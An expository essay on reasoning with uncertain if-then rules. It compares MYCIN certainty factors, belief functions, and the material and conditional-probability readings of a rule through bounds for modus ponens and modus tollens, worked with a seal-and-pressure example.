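# Modus ponens and modus tollens with uncertain rules: probability, belief functions and other graded measures

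## What should an uncertain rule let us conclude?

Modus ponens is the inference from "if A then B" and A to B. Modus tollens is the inference from "if A then B" and not-B to not-A. Both are elementary patterns of deduction in a logic where every statement is either true or false, but many of the rules people work by do not fit that logic. When a mechanic says that a failed seal makes the pressure drop, the mechanic usually means that it nearly always does, and may be only fairly sure that the seal has failed. Several theories attach numbers to such rules and facts, but they differ on what number the conclusion should get.

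In "if A then B", A is the antecedent and B the consequent. Two-valued logic treats the whole as a material implication, the statement "not A, or B", which is false in one case only:

| A | B | if A then B |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

A pattern is valid when no row of the table makes its premises true and its conclusion false. The premises of modus ponens leave only the row where A and B are both true, so B follows. The premises of modus tollens leave only the row where both are false, so not-A follows. Two similar patterns are invalid: denying the antecedent, which infers not-B from the rule and not-A, and affirming the consequent, which infers A from the rule and B. In the row where A is false and B is true, both have true premises and a false conclusion. This happens when somebody opens a valve and the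 pressure drops although the seal is sound.

### Certainty factors in MYCIN

Putting numbers on these patterns became a practical problem in the 1970s with expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as rules and apply them to cases. MYCIN, built at Stanford, diagnosed blood infections and meningitis and recommended drugs. Its builders had experience with an earlier program, DENDRAL, which interpreted mass spectra with categorical rules. But the team recalls in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* that its medical experts used more tentative words, such as "suggests" and "lends credence to".

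MYCIN's answer was the certainty factor (CF), a number from −1 to +1 on every uncertain rule and fact. Positive values express evidence for a statement, negative values evidence against it. Shortliffe, in *Details of the Consultation System*, gives as an example RULE037: if nobody knows the organism's identity for certain, its stain is gram-negative, its shape is a rod and it is aerobic, then there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae. To pass certainty from fact to conclusion, the program multiplied:

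CF(B) = CF(rule) × CF(A), provided that CF(A) exceeds 0.2

When the antecedent joined several conditions with "and", CF(A) was the lowest of their factors. If the stain is certain, the rod shape has a factor of 0.9 and the aerobic growth 0.7, then CF(A) is 0.7 and the conclusion gets 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The 0.2 threshold had no theoretical basis; the team added it to keep the program from pursuing weakly supported hypotheses and asking the physician needless questions.

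When a second rule supported the same conclusion, MYCIN combined the two positive factors x and y as x + y(1 − x), so that 0.56 and 0.5 give 0.78. For factors of opposite sign, the later version used (x + y) / (1 − the smaller of |x| and |y|).

MYCIN passed certainty only from antecedent to consequent. If the antecedent was false, or the program could not establish it, the rule was, in Shortliffe's words, "simply ignored". Each clinical parameter had a list of the rules that could change its value, and the list included only rules with that parameter in their conclusion. Strong evidence against the Enterobacteriaceae therefore did not change the program's belief about the stain. MYCIN used backward chaining, but only to search for relevant rules. It started from a goal, such as the organism's identity, found the rules that could settle it and then investigated their antecedents.

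This probably mattered little for MYCIN. Many of its rules led from signs that a laboratory could observe to a cause that it could not, so modus ponens was enough for diagnosis. Diagnosing with a rule written from cause to sign, such as the one about the seal, requires modus tollens.

Nothing in the formal definition of the certainty factor forced the restriction. Shortliffe and Buchanan defined the positive factor as the share of the remaining doubt about B that A removes:

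CF = [P(B|A) − P(B)] / [1 − P(B)]

Here P(B|A) is the conditional probability of B given A. The definition can be rewritten as 1 − P(A and not-B) / [P(A) × P(not-B)]. Replacing A with not-B and B with not-A leaves this expression unchanged, so on that definition "if not-B then not-A" has the same factor as "if A then B". But the experts' numbers were judgements, and the team had rejected a purely probabilistic reading of them, so the algebra did not justify running MYCIN's rules backwards.

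The certainty-factor model still became the standard approach to uncertainty in rule-based systems, according to the encyclopedia article *The Certainty-Factor Model*. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Shortliffe later set out its limits and recommended belief networks, which have a firm footing in probability theory. In *Approximate Deduction in Single Evidential Bodies*, a paper that dates from 1986, Ruspini (2013) aimed to add modus tollens to systems that mostly implemented extensions of modus ponens.

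### Four cases and four probabilities

The rows of the truth table are also the natural starting point for probability. A and B can be true or false in four combinations, and a full probabilistic description of the two gives each combination a number, with the four numbers adding up to 1. For instance:

| | B | not-B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| not-A | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The probability of any statement about A and B is the sum of the cells where it is true. Here P(A) = 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 and P(B) = 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6.

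The four cells must add up to 1, so any three determine the fourth. A rule with a strength and a fact with a probability supply only two constraints, which generally leaves one degree of freedom. Many different tables therefore satisfy the premises, and the probability of the conclusion varies among them. Its lowest and highest values are the bounds that the premises place on it. A method that returns a single number must add information that the premises lack, usually by making an assumption.

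### Mass, belief and plausibility

The theory of belief functions, which Arthur Dempster began in the 1960s and Glenn Shafer developed in a 1976 book, lets us assign a share of belief, called a mass, to a set of possibilities without dividing it among the members. The masses add up to 1.

Denœux (2021), in *Uncertainty Analysis using Belief Functions*, illustrates belief functions with a murder case. The suspects are Peter, John and Mary. A short-sighted witness saw the murderer and could tell only that it was a man. The witness is drunk 20% of the time. If the witness was sober, the murderer is Peter or John. If the witness was drunk, the testimony is uninformative. So the set {Peter, John} gets mass 0.8 and the set of all three suspects gets 0.2. The 0.8 is not split into 0.4 for each man, because the witness gave no basis for dividing it.

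Two numbers then describe how any statement X stands:

- Belief, Bel(X), is the total mass on sets that imply X. Bel(the murderer is a man) is 0.8. Bel(John) is 0, since no evidence singles John out.
- Plausibility, Pl(X), is the total mass on sets that do not rule X out, which equals 1 − Bel(not-X). Pl(Mary) is 0.2 and Pl(John) is 1.

One set of masses that represents everything a single source supports is a body of evidence. To combine the masses of two independent sources, the theory uses Dempster's rule. In Denœux's example the police also find a blond hair, and John and Mary are blond. The hair means something only if somebody cleaned the room before the crime, which has a chance of 0.6. The second source therefore gives 0.6 to {John, Mary} and 0.4 to all three. Dempster's rule multiplies each mass of one source by each mass of the other and gives the product to the suspects that the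 two sets share:

| | {John, Mary}, 0.6 | all three, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| {Peter, John}, 0.8 | {John}, 0.48 | {Peter, John}, 0.32 |
| all three, 0.2 | {John, Mary}, 0.12 | all three, 0.08 |

Belief in John's guilt has gone from 0 to 0.48, although neither source pointed to John alone.

Suppose only Mary is blond. The witness being sober and the room being clean are now incompatible, since no suspect is both a man and Mary. The rule discards that combination, with its 0.48, and divides the other products by the remaining 0.52. Mary gets 0.12/0.52, about 0.23, the two men together get about 0.62, and about 0.15 stays on all three. In general, if κ is the discarded total, the combined mass of a non-empty set X is the sum of m₁(Y) × m₂(Z) over all pairs Y, Z whose intersection is X, divided by 1 − κ.

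Pichon (2025), in *Introduction to the theory of belief functions*, states that the rule assumes the sources are independent and that both are reliable, meaning that each message is true, whatever it turns out to mean. A large κ is a sign that one of these assumptions is wrong. Some versions of the theory therefore keep the contradictory mass instead of removing it and rescaling the rest.

### Ignorance and a probability of one half

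Unlike a single probability, masses can distinguish ignorance from knowledge that outcomes are equally likely. If a source offers no information, the whole mass of 1 goes to the set of all possibilities, and every statement that is neither certain nor impossible gets belief 0 and plausibility 1. If a coin is known to be fair, heads has belief 0.5 and plausibility 0.5. With a single probability, a person who has never seen the coin and a person who has tossed it ten thousand times may both answer "one half".

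The usual argument for assigning probability 1/2 under ignorance is the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probabilities when no evidence favours any of them. Denœux objects that the result then depends on how finely the possibilities are divided. If the possibilities for a seal are "failed" and "not failed", failure gets 1/2. If they are "cracked", "dislodged" and "not failed", failure gets 2/3, although the evidence about the seal is the same.

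The wine and water paradox raises the same problem for quantities. Suppose a liquid contains wine and water in a ratio somewhere between 1/3 and 3. If every value of the wine-to-water ratio is equally likely, the chance that it is at most 2 is 5/8. This is the same event as the water-to-wine ratio being at least 1/2, but if every value of that ratio is equally likely, the chance is 15/16. Defenders of indifference reply that one should describe the problem as finely as present knowledge allows. Denœux answers that a description can always become finer, and in the wine example there is no reason to prefer either ratio.

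In *Uncertainty Management for Fuzzy Decision Support Systems*, a paper from the late 1980s, Eick (2013) complains that rule-based systems with one number per statement mostly treat "unknown" as a probability of 0.5. Eick includes MYCIN among them, although the midpoint of MYCIN's scale is 0. Eick instead gives each statement an interval. For example, [0.4, 0.99] means that 40% of the probability supports the statement, 1% goes against it and 59% is uncommitted, while [0, 1] means that nothing is known.

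### What does 0.9 measure?

We will apply every method to the same example, the rule "if the seal has failed (A), the pressure drops (B)", with strength 0.9. In the forward case, we have evidence to degree 0.8 that the seal has failed, and we want to know how strongly to expect a pressure drop. In the backward case, we have evidence to degree 0.7 that the pressure has not dropped, and we want to know how strongly to conclude that the seal is sound.

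We have to decide what the 0.9 means before we can calculate with it. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* concedes that the factors on MYCIN's rules mixed several things. A rule about burned patients gave the bacterium Pseudomonas extra weight because it is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics, which is a reason to treat it but not evidence that it is present. A factor of 0.2 could mean a fairly precise increase in probability, or that the rule's writer was only 20% certain that the link existed.

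Three cleaner answers are available. On the material reading, 0.9 is the probability of "not A, or B" over all cases, including those in which the seal is sound. On the conditional reading, 0.9 is P(B|A), the probability of a pressure drop among the cases in which the seal has failed. These quantities differ in the table of four probabilities above, where the material implication has probability 0.9, because it is false only when A holds without B, but P(B|A) is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The certainty factor, by its formal definition, is 0.5. Eick presents the material and conditional readings as rival ways to extend a rule whose author has considered only what happens when A is certain.

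The remaining answer treats 0.9 as belief mass, the chance that the evidence behind the rule establishes it. There is a 0.1 chance that the evidence establishes nothing, so that 0.1 does not count as evidence for a failed seal with steady pressure.

### Five tests

A method for uncertain rules should keep as much as possible of what makes the two-valued patterns useful. Five tests make this requirement specific enough to compare methods.

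1. With certain premises, the method gives the classical answer: B from the rule and A, not-A from the rule and not-B. This is the least one can ask of a generalisation.
2. With certain premises, denying the antecedent and affirming the consequent yield nothing. The rule that rain wets the street gives no information about streets in dry weather. Someone who sees a wet street may reasonably think rain more likely than before, but that takes a prior probability of rain, which the rule does not contain.
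3. Strong premises give a strong conclusion. If the rule and the fact both stand at 0.99 and the method still allows the conclusion any value from 0 to 1, it is safe and useless.
4. One rule serves both directions. The expert states the rule and its strength once, and the same number works forwards and backwards. Without this an expert has to write "if not-B then not-A" as a separate rule, with a strength that may not fit the original.
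5. Ignorance about the premises stays visible in the conclusion. If nobody has inspected the seal, a method that enters 0.5 and multiplies by 0.9 reports 0.45 for a pressure drop. That figure looks like a measured risk, and no one has measured anything.

MYCIN's certainty factors illustrate the tests. For modus ponens, the seal rule gives 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and it gives 1 when the premises are certain, as it should. Both invalid patterns yield no conclusion, because the program ignores a rule with a false antecedent and never revises an antecedent in light of its consequent. The second restriction also rules out modus tollens. Evidence of 0.7 that the pressure is steady does not change the belief about the seal, and neither would complete certainty. Certainty factors represent ignorance only in part. A seal that nobody has inspected has a factor of 0, and the rule draws no conclusion from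 it. But two pieces of evidence at +0.8 and −0.8 also combine to 0, so the factor does not distinguish a lack of evidence from strong conflicting evidence.

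## What follows if the rule is read as "not A, or B"?

On the material reading, the strength of the seal rule is the probability that "the seal has not failed, or the pressure drops" is true. Because the rule is then an ordinary statement, the laws of probability determine what follows from it by modus ponens or modus tollens.

### Bounds in both directions

Write m for the probability of the material implication. The implication is false only when A holds without B, so P(A and not-B) = 1 − m. For modus ponens we also have P(A), the total of the A row in the four-case table. The other cell in that row must therefore be

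P(A and B) = P(A) − (1 − m) = P(A) + m − 1

The premises settle nothing beyond this. The not-A row adds up to 1 − P(A), and any split of that amount between B and not-B is compatible with them. If none of it goes to B, then P(B) is P(A) + m − 1. If all of it does, P(B) is m. Hence

P(A) + m − 1 ≤ P(B) ≤ m

In the running example P(A) = 0.8 and m = 0.9, so the probability of a pressure drop lies between 0.70 and 0.90. It is 0.70 if the pressure never drops while the seal is sound, and 0.90 if some other cause always makes it drop when the seal is sound.

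Modus tollens starts from the not-B column, which totals 0.7. A failed seal with steady pressure takes up 0.1 of it, which leaves 0.6 for a sound seal with steady pressure. The other column holds the remaining 0.3, and the premises do not say how much of that belongs to sound seals. So P(not-A) lies between 0.60 and 0.90, or in general

P(not-B) + m − 1 ≤ P(not-A) ≤ m

The two results have the same form because "if not-B then not-A", read materially, is "B, or not A", which is the original rule reordered and so has the same probability m. Modus tollens is then modus ponens applied to the reversed rule, and substituting not-B for A and not-A for B turns the first formula into the second. *On Basic Probability Logic Inequalities* (Boričić Joksimović, 2021) derives the backward bounds this way, credits the forward ones to Theodore Hailperin and the backward ones to Carl Wagner, and shows that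 neither pair can be any narrower.

The lower bound limits the doubt about the conclusion to the sum of the doubts about the fact and the rule. If the doubt about the seal is 0.2 and the doubt about the rule is 0.1, the doubt about the pressure drop is at most 0.3. The width of the interval depends only on the probability of the fact. It is 1 − P(A) for modus ponens and 1 − P(not-B) for modus tollens, so a more probable rule moves the interval upwards without narrowing it.

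This method does well on most of the five tests. When the premises are certain, the valid patterns give certain conclusions, and the two invalid patterns allow the conclusion any probability from 0 to 1. If both premises of a valid pattern have probability 0.99, the conclusion has probability at least 0.98. The same probability for the rule works for both modus ponens and modus tollens.

This reading is more awkward when nobody has inspected the seal. The rule alone allows P(B) anywhere from 0 to 0.9, which is suitably wide. But a strength of exactly 0.9 also means that a failed seal with steady pressure has probability 0.1, so the seal must have at least a 0.1 chance of having failed. It is odd that an imperfect rule implies this about an uninspected seal. We can avoid the problem by taking the strength as "at least 0.9". The lower bounds then stay the same and the upper bounds rise to 1,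 so the example gives 0.70 to 1 forwards and 0.60 to 1 backwards.

### From Boole to possible worlds

In *The Laws of Thought* (1854), George Boole posed the general problem of finding the limits that the given probabilities of some statements place on the probability of another. He also asked when the given probabilities are compatible with one another, and called the requirements "conditions of possible experience". Boričić Joksimović quotes Hailperin's remark that in one example Boole confused the two readings of a rule, the probability of a conditional and a conditional probability, and so solved a different problem from the one stated.

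Boole's work had little influence for a century. Hailperin, quoted in van der Gaag's *Partially Specified Probability Measures in Expert Systems*, judged that people never clearly understood Boole's ideas on probability, thought them wrong and "simply by-passed" them. In 1965 Hailperin showed that the bounds can be found by linear programming, which finds the lowest or highest value of a sum subject to linear equations and inequalities. Several others later arrived at the same formulation, according to *Probabilistic Satisfiability with Imprecise Probabilities* (Hansen, Jaumard and colleagues, 1999). Adams and Levine used it in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* (1975) to find how uncertain the conclusion of a valid argument can be. They left out arguments containing "if" because they found it plausible that the probability of a conditional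 is a conditional probability.

Nilsson wrote *Probabilistic Logic* (1986) with expert systems in mind, many of which relied on techniques with little theoretical justification. Nilsson starts with the set of possible worlds, each of which is one consistent way of making the statements true or false. Each world gets a probability, as each cell of the four-case table does. If all the probabilities are 0 or 1, this is ordinary logic.

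The seal example has four worlds, with probabilities p₁ to p₄:

| World | Seal | Pressure | Forwards, lowest | Forwards, highest | Backwards, lowest | Backwards, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | failed | drops | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | failed | steady | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | sound | drops | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 4 | sound | steady | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The pressure drops in worlds 1 and 3, so the forward programme is to find the lowest and highest values of p₁ + p₃ such that:

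- p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ = 1, because one of the worlds is the actual one;
- p₁ + p₂ = 0.8, the probability that the seal has failed;
- p₁ + p₃ + p₄ = 0.9, the probability of the rule;
- no probability is negative.

The first and third equations give p₂ = 0.1. The second then gives p₁ = 0.7, which leaves p₃ + p₄ = 0.2. For the backward programme, p₂ + p₄ = 0.7 replaces the second equation, and the sum to minimise and maximise is p₃ + p₄. The last four columns of the table show the solutions.

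To get a single number, Nilsson considers the distribution with maximum entropy, which adds the least information to the premises. In the forward case it divides the free 0.2 equally between worlds 3 and 4, which gives P(B) = 0.80, the midpoint of the interval. This is the principle of indifference again, and the premises give no reason to assume that the pressure drops in half of the cases with a sound seal.

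The programme grows quickly, because n basic statements give up to 2ⁿ worlds: 1,024 for ten statements and more than a billion for thirty. Worlds that agree on every sentence in the problem can be merged, so L sentences never need more than 2ᴸ worlds, but this helps only when there are few sentences. Nilsson thought the exact method impractical for even a dozen or so sentences. He proposed shortcuts, such as dropping sentences that share no basic statement with the question, or including only worlds that lie close to the given probabilities.

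Hansen and colleagues describe a way to solve the full problem without writing it out. The solver starts with a few worlds and finds the best bound for them. It then searches for another world that would improve the bound, adds it and solves again, until no such world exists. Nobody knows a fast general method for this kind of search, but by 1999 the technique could handle several hundred sentences.

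### Rules about improbable things

Suppose a mechanic gives the seal rule a strength of 0.9 and adds that only 5% of seals have failed. On the material reading these figures are inconsistent, though most people would see no conflict, because a strength of 0.9 requires a failed seal with steady pressure in 10% of all cases. In general, P(A) and m must add up to at least 1. Nilsson suggested repairing inconsistent figures by moving them to a nearby consistent set, but here that would change numbers the mechanic had good reason to give.

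A problem with this reading is that the rule counts as true whenever its antecedent is false. If P(A) = 0.01, the probability of A and not-B is at most 0.01, so "if A then B" has a probability of at least 0.99. The same holds for "if A then not-B". The two probabilities always add up to 2 − P(A), which is 1.99 here. If seals rarely fail, "if a seal fails, the pressure drops" and "if a seal fails, the pressure stays steady" are both nearly certain.

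These are the paradoxes of material implication in probabilistic form. Pfeifer and Kleiter (2006) list three of them in *Inference in Conditional Probability Logic*. If not-A has a probability of at least x, so does "if A then B". The same is true if B has a probability of at least x. And if "if A then C" has a probability of at least x, so does "if A and B then C", whatever B is. For example, if the seal rule has a probability of 0.9, then "if the seal has failed and a backup pump is holding the pressure up, the pressure drops" has a probability of at least 0.9. In all three cases, the corresponding conditional probability can still be anywhere between 0 and 1 given the premise, and Pfeifer and Kleiter count this as a reason to prefer the conditional reading.

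The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) gives the example of a person who thinks the Republicans will lose an election and rejects the idea that they will double income tax if they win. These opinions are sensible together, but they are grossly inconsistent on the material reading, under which anyone who thinks a Republican win unlikely must think "if they win, they will double income tax" likely.

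The philosopher Paul Grice defended the material reading by distinguishing what is true from what is helpful to say. Someone who knows that John is in the pub can truthfully but misleadingly say "he is in the pub or the library", and Grice thought that odd conditionals were similar. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* replies that the difficulty also concerns belief, since a person who thinks John is in the pub may rationally disbelieve "if he's not in the pub, he's in the library". This reply seems right for knowledge bases, where a rule's strength represents how far to believe the rule.

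The practical damage is greatest when somebody estimates strengths from data. The two readings are related by

m = 1 − P(A) × [1 − P(B|A)]

Take 10,000 records, of which 100 show a failed seal:

| Failures followed by a pressure drop | Share of failures | m for "if A then B" | m for "if A then not-B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 100 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| 50 of 100 | 0.5 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| 0 of 100 | 0 | 0.990 | 1.000 |

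The strength would be between 0.99 and 1 whether the records showed that failure always causes a drop or that it never does, because the strength mostly measures how rare failures are. Adding 90,000 records of sound seals would raise the middle figure from 0.995 to 0.9995, although those records contain no information about what happens when a seal fails.

Jahn and Scheutz (2023), in *Generalizing Probabilistic Material Implication and Bayesian Conditionals*, study a family of measures that makes the source of the problem visible. A parameter γ sets how much of the probability of not-A counts as support for the rule:

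strength = [P(A and B) + γ × P(not-A)] / [P(A) + γ × P(not-A)]

Setting γ = 1 gives the material reading, and γ = 0 gives the conditional one. In the middle row of the table, the strength rises from 0.5 at γ = 0 to about 0.95 at γ = 0.1. When failures are rare, even a tenth of the sound seals outweighs the evidence from the failed ones.

A strength estimated in this way can also produce contradictions when applied to a particular machine. Suppose half of the recorded failures led to a drop, so that "if A then B" and "if A then not-B" both have m = 0.995. If an inspection then raises P(A) for one machine to 0.8, the two rules give P(B) ≥ 0.795 and P(not-B) ≥ 0.795. The contradiction comes from keeping the old m. If half of the failures still lead to a drop, m for this machine is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, and P(B) lies between 0.4 and 0.6.

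Nilsson avoids the mistake by separating general knowledge from new evidence about a case. The general figures give P(B|A) = (0.01 + 0.995 − 1)/0.01 = 0.5. Nilsson then weights the conditional probabilities by the new probability of A, assuming that the evidence bears on B only through A. This gives 0.5 × 0.8 plus a value between 0 and 0.2, which is again 0.4 to 0.6. So the material reading can handle new evidence, but only by using the conditional probability, which is sensitive to small errors in m. With P(A) = 0.01, an error of 0.001 in m changes P(B|A) by 0.1.

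### When the forbidden case is all we know

The best argument for the material reading concerns people who have no such records. In the *Stanford Encyclopedia*'s example, a bag holds two balls, x and y, and all you know about their colours is that at least one is red. You can conclude that if x is not red, y is red. The only combination you have ruled out is that neither ball is red, and the material implication is exactly the statement that this combination does not occur. You don't need to estimate how often x is red or how the two colours are correlated.

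The same can happen with the seal. Suppose an old inspection note rules out the combination of a failed seal and steady pressure on this machine, and the note is correct with probability 0.9. Nobody knows how often such seals fail or what usually happens when they do. The material implication then has a probability of at least 0.9, so if the seal has failed with probability 0.8, the probability of a pressure drop is at least 0.7. This holds however the note's reliability and the seal's state depend on each other. Jahn and Scheutz also consider material implication arguably suitable when information about prior or conditional probabilities is missing. They add that the usual conditional probability cannot be used for inference when P(A) = 0, whereas m always has a value.

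Both numbers must still describe the same state of knowledge. If a mechanic opens the machine and finds a failed seal, the discovery may also cast doubt on the note, for example if the note said the seal was sound. The 0.9 then needs to be reassessed before it is combined with the new probability of A.

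## What follows if the rule is read as a conditional probability?

If the rule is read as a conditional probability, the strength of the seal rule is P(B|A), so records of sound seals do not affect it. The strength is also compatible with any probability of A. For example, a mechanic can consistently set it at 0.9 and also say that only 5% of seals have failed.

### Modus ponens

Write c for P(B|A) and a for P(A). The pressure can drop with a failed seal or with a sound one, so the law of total probability gives

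P(B) = P(A) × P(B|A) + P(not-A) × P(B|not-A) = ac + (1 − a)q

where q stands for P(B|not-A), the chance of a drop when the seal is sound. The premises do not restrict q. If it is 0, P(B) is ac, and if it is 1, P(B) is ac + 1 − a. Hence

ac ≤ P(B) ≤ ac + 1 − a

In the running example a = 0.8 and c = 0.9, so the probability of a pressure drop lies between 0.72 and 0.92.

The material reading gave 0.70 to 0.90 for the same numbers. The interval is 1 − a wide on both readings, as Jahn and Scheutz also find in *Investigating a Generalization of Probabilistic Material Implication and Bayesian Conditionals*, because neither reading constrains the pressure when the seal is sound. The lower bound is higher on the conditional reading because the doubt about the rule applies only to failed seals, so a failed seal with steady pressure has probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 instead of 0.1.

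The range for P(B) is wider when the fact is doubtful than when the rule is equally doubtful. Pfeifer (2019) swaps the two values in an example from the lecture slides *Probability logic, language, and the mind*. If P(A) = 0.7 and the rule has strength 0.9, P(B) lies between 0.63 and 0.93. If P(A) = 0.9 and the rule has strength 0.7, it lies between 0.63 and 0.73. The lower bound is the product of the two values both times, but the upper bound is higher when A is less probable, because the rule gives no information about cases where A is false.

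Often we know the premises only within ranges. Suppose P(A) lies between a₁ and a₂ and the rule's strength between c₁ and c₂. Pfeifer and Kleiter show that P(B) then lies between a₁c₁ and 1 − a₁(1 − c₂). These bounds don't depend on a₂, because raising P(A) only narrows the interval from both ends. If the seal rule has a strength of at least 0.9, P(B) in the running example lies between 0.72 and 1. If nobody has inspected the seal, a₁ is 0 and P(B) can be anything from 0 to 1.

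### Modus tollens

For the backward pattern we know c and n = P(not-B), but not a. The rule divides the probability of a failed seal into a part ca with a pressure drop and a part (1 − c)a with steady pressure. The first part cannot exceed the total probability of a drop, and the second cannot exceed the total probability of steady pressure:

ca ≤ 1 − n and (1 − c)a ≤ n

Solving each inequality for a and subtracting from 1 gives

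P(not-A) ≥ the largest of 0, (c + n − 1)/c and (1 − c − n)/(1 − c)

If c is 0 or 1, we omit the fraction that would require division by zero. Any value of a that satisfies both inequalities produces a proper four-case table, so the lower bound cannot be any higher. The upper bound is 1, because the premises allow A to be arbitrarily improbable.

In the running example, c = 0.9 and n = 0.7. The first inequality is 0.9a ≤ 0.3, so the probability that the seal has failed is at most 1/3. The second is 0.1a ≤ 0.7, which is always true. So P(not-A) lies between 0.667 and 1. It equals the lower bound if the pressure never drops when the seal is sound. The table then has 0.3 for a failed seal with a drop, 0.033 for a failed seal with steady pressure and 0.667 for a sound seal with steady pressure.

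Carl Wagner published the lower bound in 2004, and Wallmann and Kleiter give another proof in *Degradation in Probability Logic*. The second fraction matters when the rule is weak and B is probable. With c = 0.1 and n = 0.2, it gives 0.7/0.9 = 0.778. A failed seal would usually leave the pressure steady, but steady pressure is rare, so failed seals must be rare too. This inference is modus tollens with the rule "if A then not-B", which has strength 0.9. Both fractions are 0 only when c + n = 1, and P(not-A) can then take any value from 0 to 1.

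The bound for ranges needs some care. The first fraction rises with both c and n, so its lowest value comes from the low ends c₁ and n₁. The second falls as either of them rises, so its lowest value comes from the high ends c₂ and n₂. The result is

P(not-A) ≥ the largest of 0, (c₁ + n₁ − 1)/c₁ and (1 − c₂ − n₂)/(1 − c₂)

If the strength is between 0.85 and 0.95 and P(not-B) between 0.6 and 0.8, the bound is 0.45/0.85 = 0.529.

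The interval formula in Pfeifer and Kleiter is different and cannot be right. For the exact values c = 0.3 and n = 0.9, it gives a lower bound of 2 instead of 0.2/0.3 = 0.667, because one numerator is n − c where it should be c + n − 1. Even with that corrected, the formula is still wrong because it pairs the low end of one range with the high end of the other and takes the larger result. For the ranges above, this gives a lower bound of 0.765, but a strength of 0.85 and a P(not-B) of 0.6 are both allowed and permit a P(not-A) of 0.529. Pfeifer's version for exact values has a different error, with 1 − n instead of 1 − c as the denominator of the second fraction.

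### Why the rule cannot be reversed

The material reading gives "if not-B then not-A" the same strength as "if A then B". On the conditional reading the reversed rule has the strength P(not-A|not-B), and P(B|A) does not determine it. Consider 1,000 machines at a routine check and 1,000 on a repair bench:

| | Routine check | Repair bench |
|---|---|---|
| Failed seal, pressure drops | 9 | 810 |
| Failed seal, pressure steady | 1 | 90 |
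| Sound seal, pressure drops | 10 | 10 |
| Sound seal, pressure steady | 980 | 90 |
| P(B\|A) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| P(not-A\|not-B) | 980/981, about 0.999 | 90/180 = 0.5 |

The rule is equally strong at the routine check and on the bench. Steady pressure is excellent evidence of a sound seal at the routine check, but on the bench it leaves unclear whether the seal is sound. If every machine with a sound seal lost pressure for some other reason, the reversed rule would have strength 0.

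Modus tollens still gives a lower bound on P(not-A), because the additional premise P(not-B) limits how common failed seals can be. On the bench, P(not-B) is 0.18, so P(not-A) must be at least 0.08/0.9 = 0.089, and its actual value is 0.1. At the routine check, P(not-B) is 0.981, the bound is 0.979 and the actual value is 0.99. These bounds apply to the share of sound seals among all machines. The rule's strength alone does not limit the share among machines with steady pressure.

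### Valid inferences and informative ones

Pfeifer and Kleiter call an inference informative if the probabilities of its premises can restrict the conclusion to less than the whole range from 0 to 1. They find that this does not coincide with validity in two-valued logic:

| Inference | Valid | Informative |
|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | yes | yes |
| Modus tollens | yes | yes |
| Contraposition: from "if A then B" to "if not-B then not-A" | yes | no |
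| Transitivity: from "if A then B" and "if B then C" to "if A then C" | yes | no |
| Strengthening the antecedent: from "if A then B" to "if A and C then B" | yes | no |
| Denying the antecedent | no | yes |
| Affirming the consequent | no | yes |
| From A to an unrelated B | no | no |

Transitivity fails in a familiar example about birds. In Pfeifer's figures, a penguin is a bird with probability 0.99 and a bird can fly with probability 0.95, but a penguin can fly with probability 0.01. Strengthening the antecedent also fails. If 90 of 100 machines with failed seals lose pressure and five of the 100 have a backup pump, all five may be among the ten that keep their pressure. In that case, the probability of a pressure drop is 0.9 given a failed seal but 0 given a failed seal and a backup pump.

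This is a reasonable result for practical rules, which usually have exceptions. It also shows what information would repair the inference. If 60 of the 100 machines have a backup pump, at least 50 of those 60 must lose pressure, because only ten machines keep it. In general,

P(B|A and C) ≥ [P(B|A) + P(C|A) − 1] / P(C|A)

This inference, called cautious monotonicity, belongs to System P, a standard set of rules for reasoning with exceptions. All the rules of System P are valid and informative.

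The two fallacies are informative, but only modestly. If the seal rule has strength 0.9 and the seal is sound with probability 0.9, denying the antecedent puts the probability of steady pressure between 0.01 and 0.91. Those limits come entirely from the 0.1 chance that the seal has failed. Whether a sound seal makes steady pressure more likely depends on P(B|not-A), P(A) and P(B), as *Denying The Antecedent Probabilized* (2014) points out, and the rule gives none of these values.

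Affirming the consequent gives only an upper limit on P(A), which follows from the same two inequalities as modus tollens. If P(B|A) = 0.9 and the pressure has dropped with probability 0.7, the probability that the seal has failed is at most 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.778. Pfeifer and Kleiter add that P(A) must be 1 when P(B|A) equals P(B), but this is a mistake, because P(B|A) equals P(B) whenever the seal and the pressure are independent, whatever P(A) is.

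When all the premises have probability 1, the conclusions of modus ponens and modus tollens also have probability 1, while both fallacies allow any probability from 0 to 1. To study less certain premises, Pfeifer and Kleiter averaged the conclusion's probability over a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 combinations of premise probabilities, all above a chosen threshold. As the threshold rises, the two valid patterns give conclusions with probabilities close to 1 and narrow intervals. For the fallacies, the average stays near 0.5 and the intervals are wide. The bounds are also useful in psychology, where *Towards a Mental Probability Logic* (Pfeifer and Kleiter, 2005) proposes probability logic as a standard for evaluating human inferences.

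Whether strengthening the antecedent should count as valid therefore depends on how certain the premises are. In their account of conditionals, Égré, Rossi and Sprenger (2024) use one logic for certain premises, where strengthening the antecedent holds, and another for uncertain premises, where it fails. Modus ponens holds in both, but under uncertainty only for rules that don't contain other rules.

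### The sum of the doubts

The limit on doubt about the conclusion under the material reading is a special case of a theorem central to the philosopher Ernest Adams's work. If a statement's uncertainty is 1 minus its probability, the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits Patrick Suppes with the original proof in 1966.

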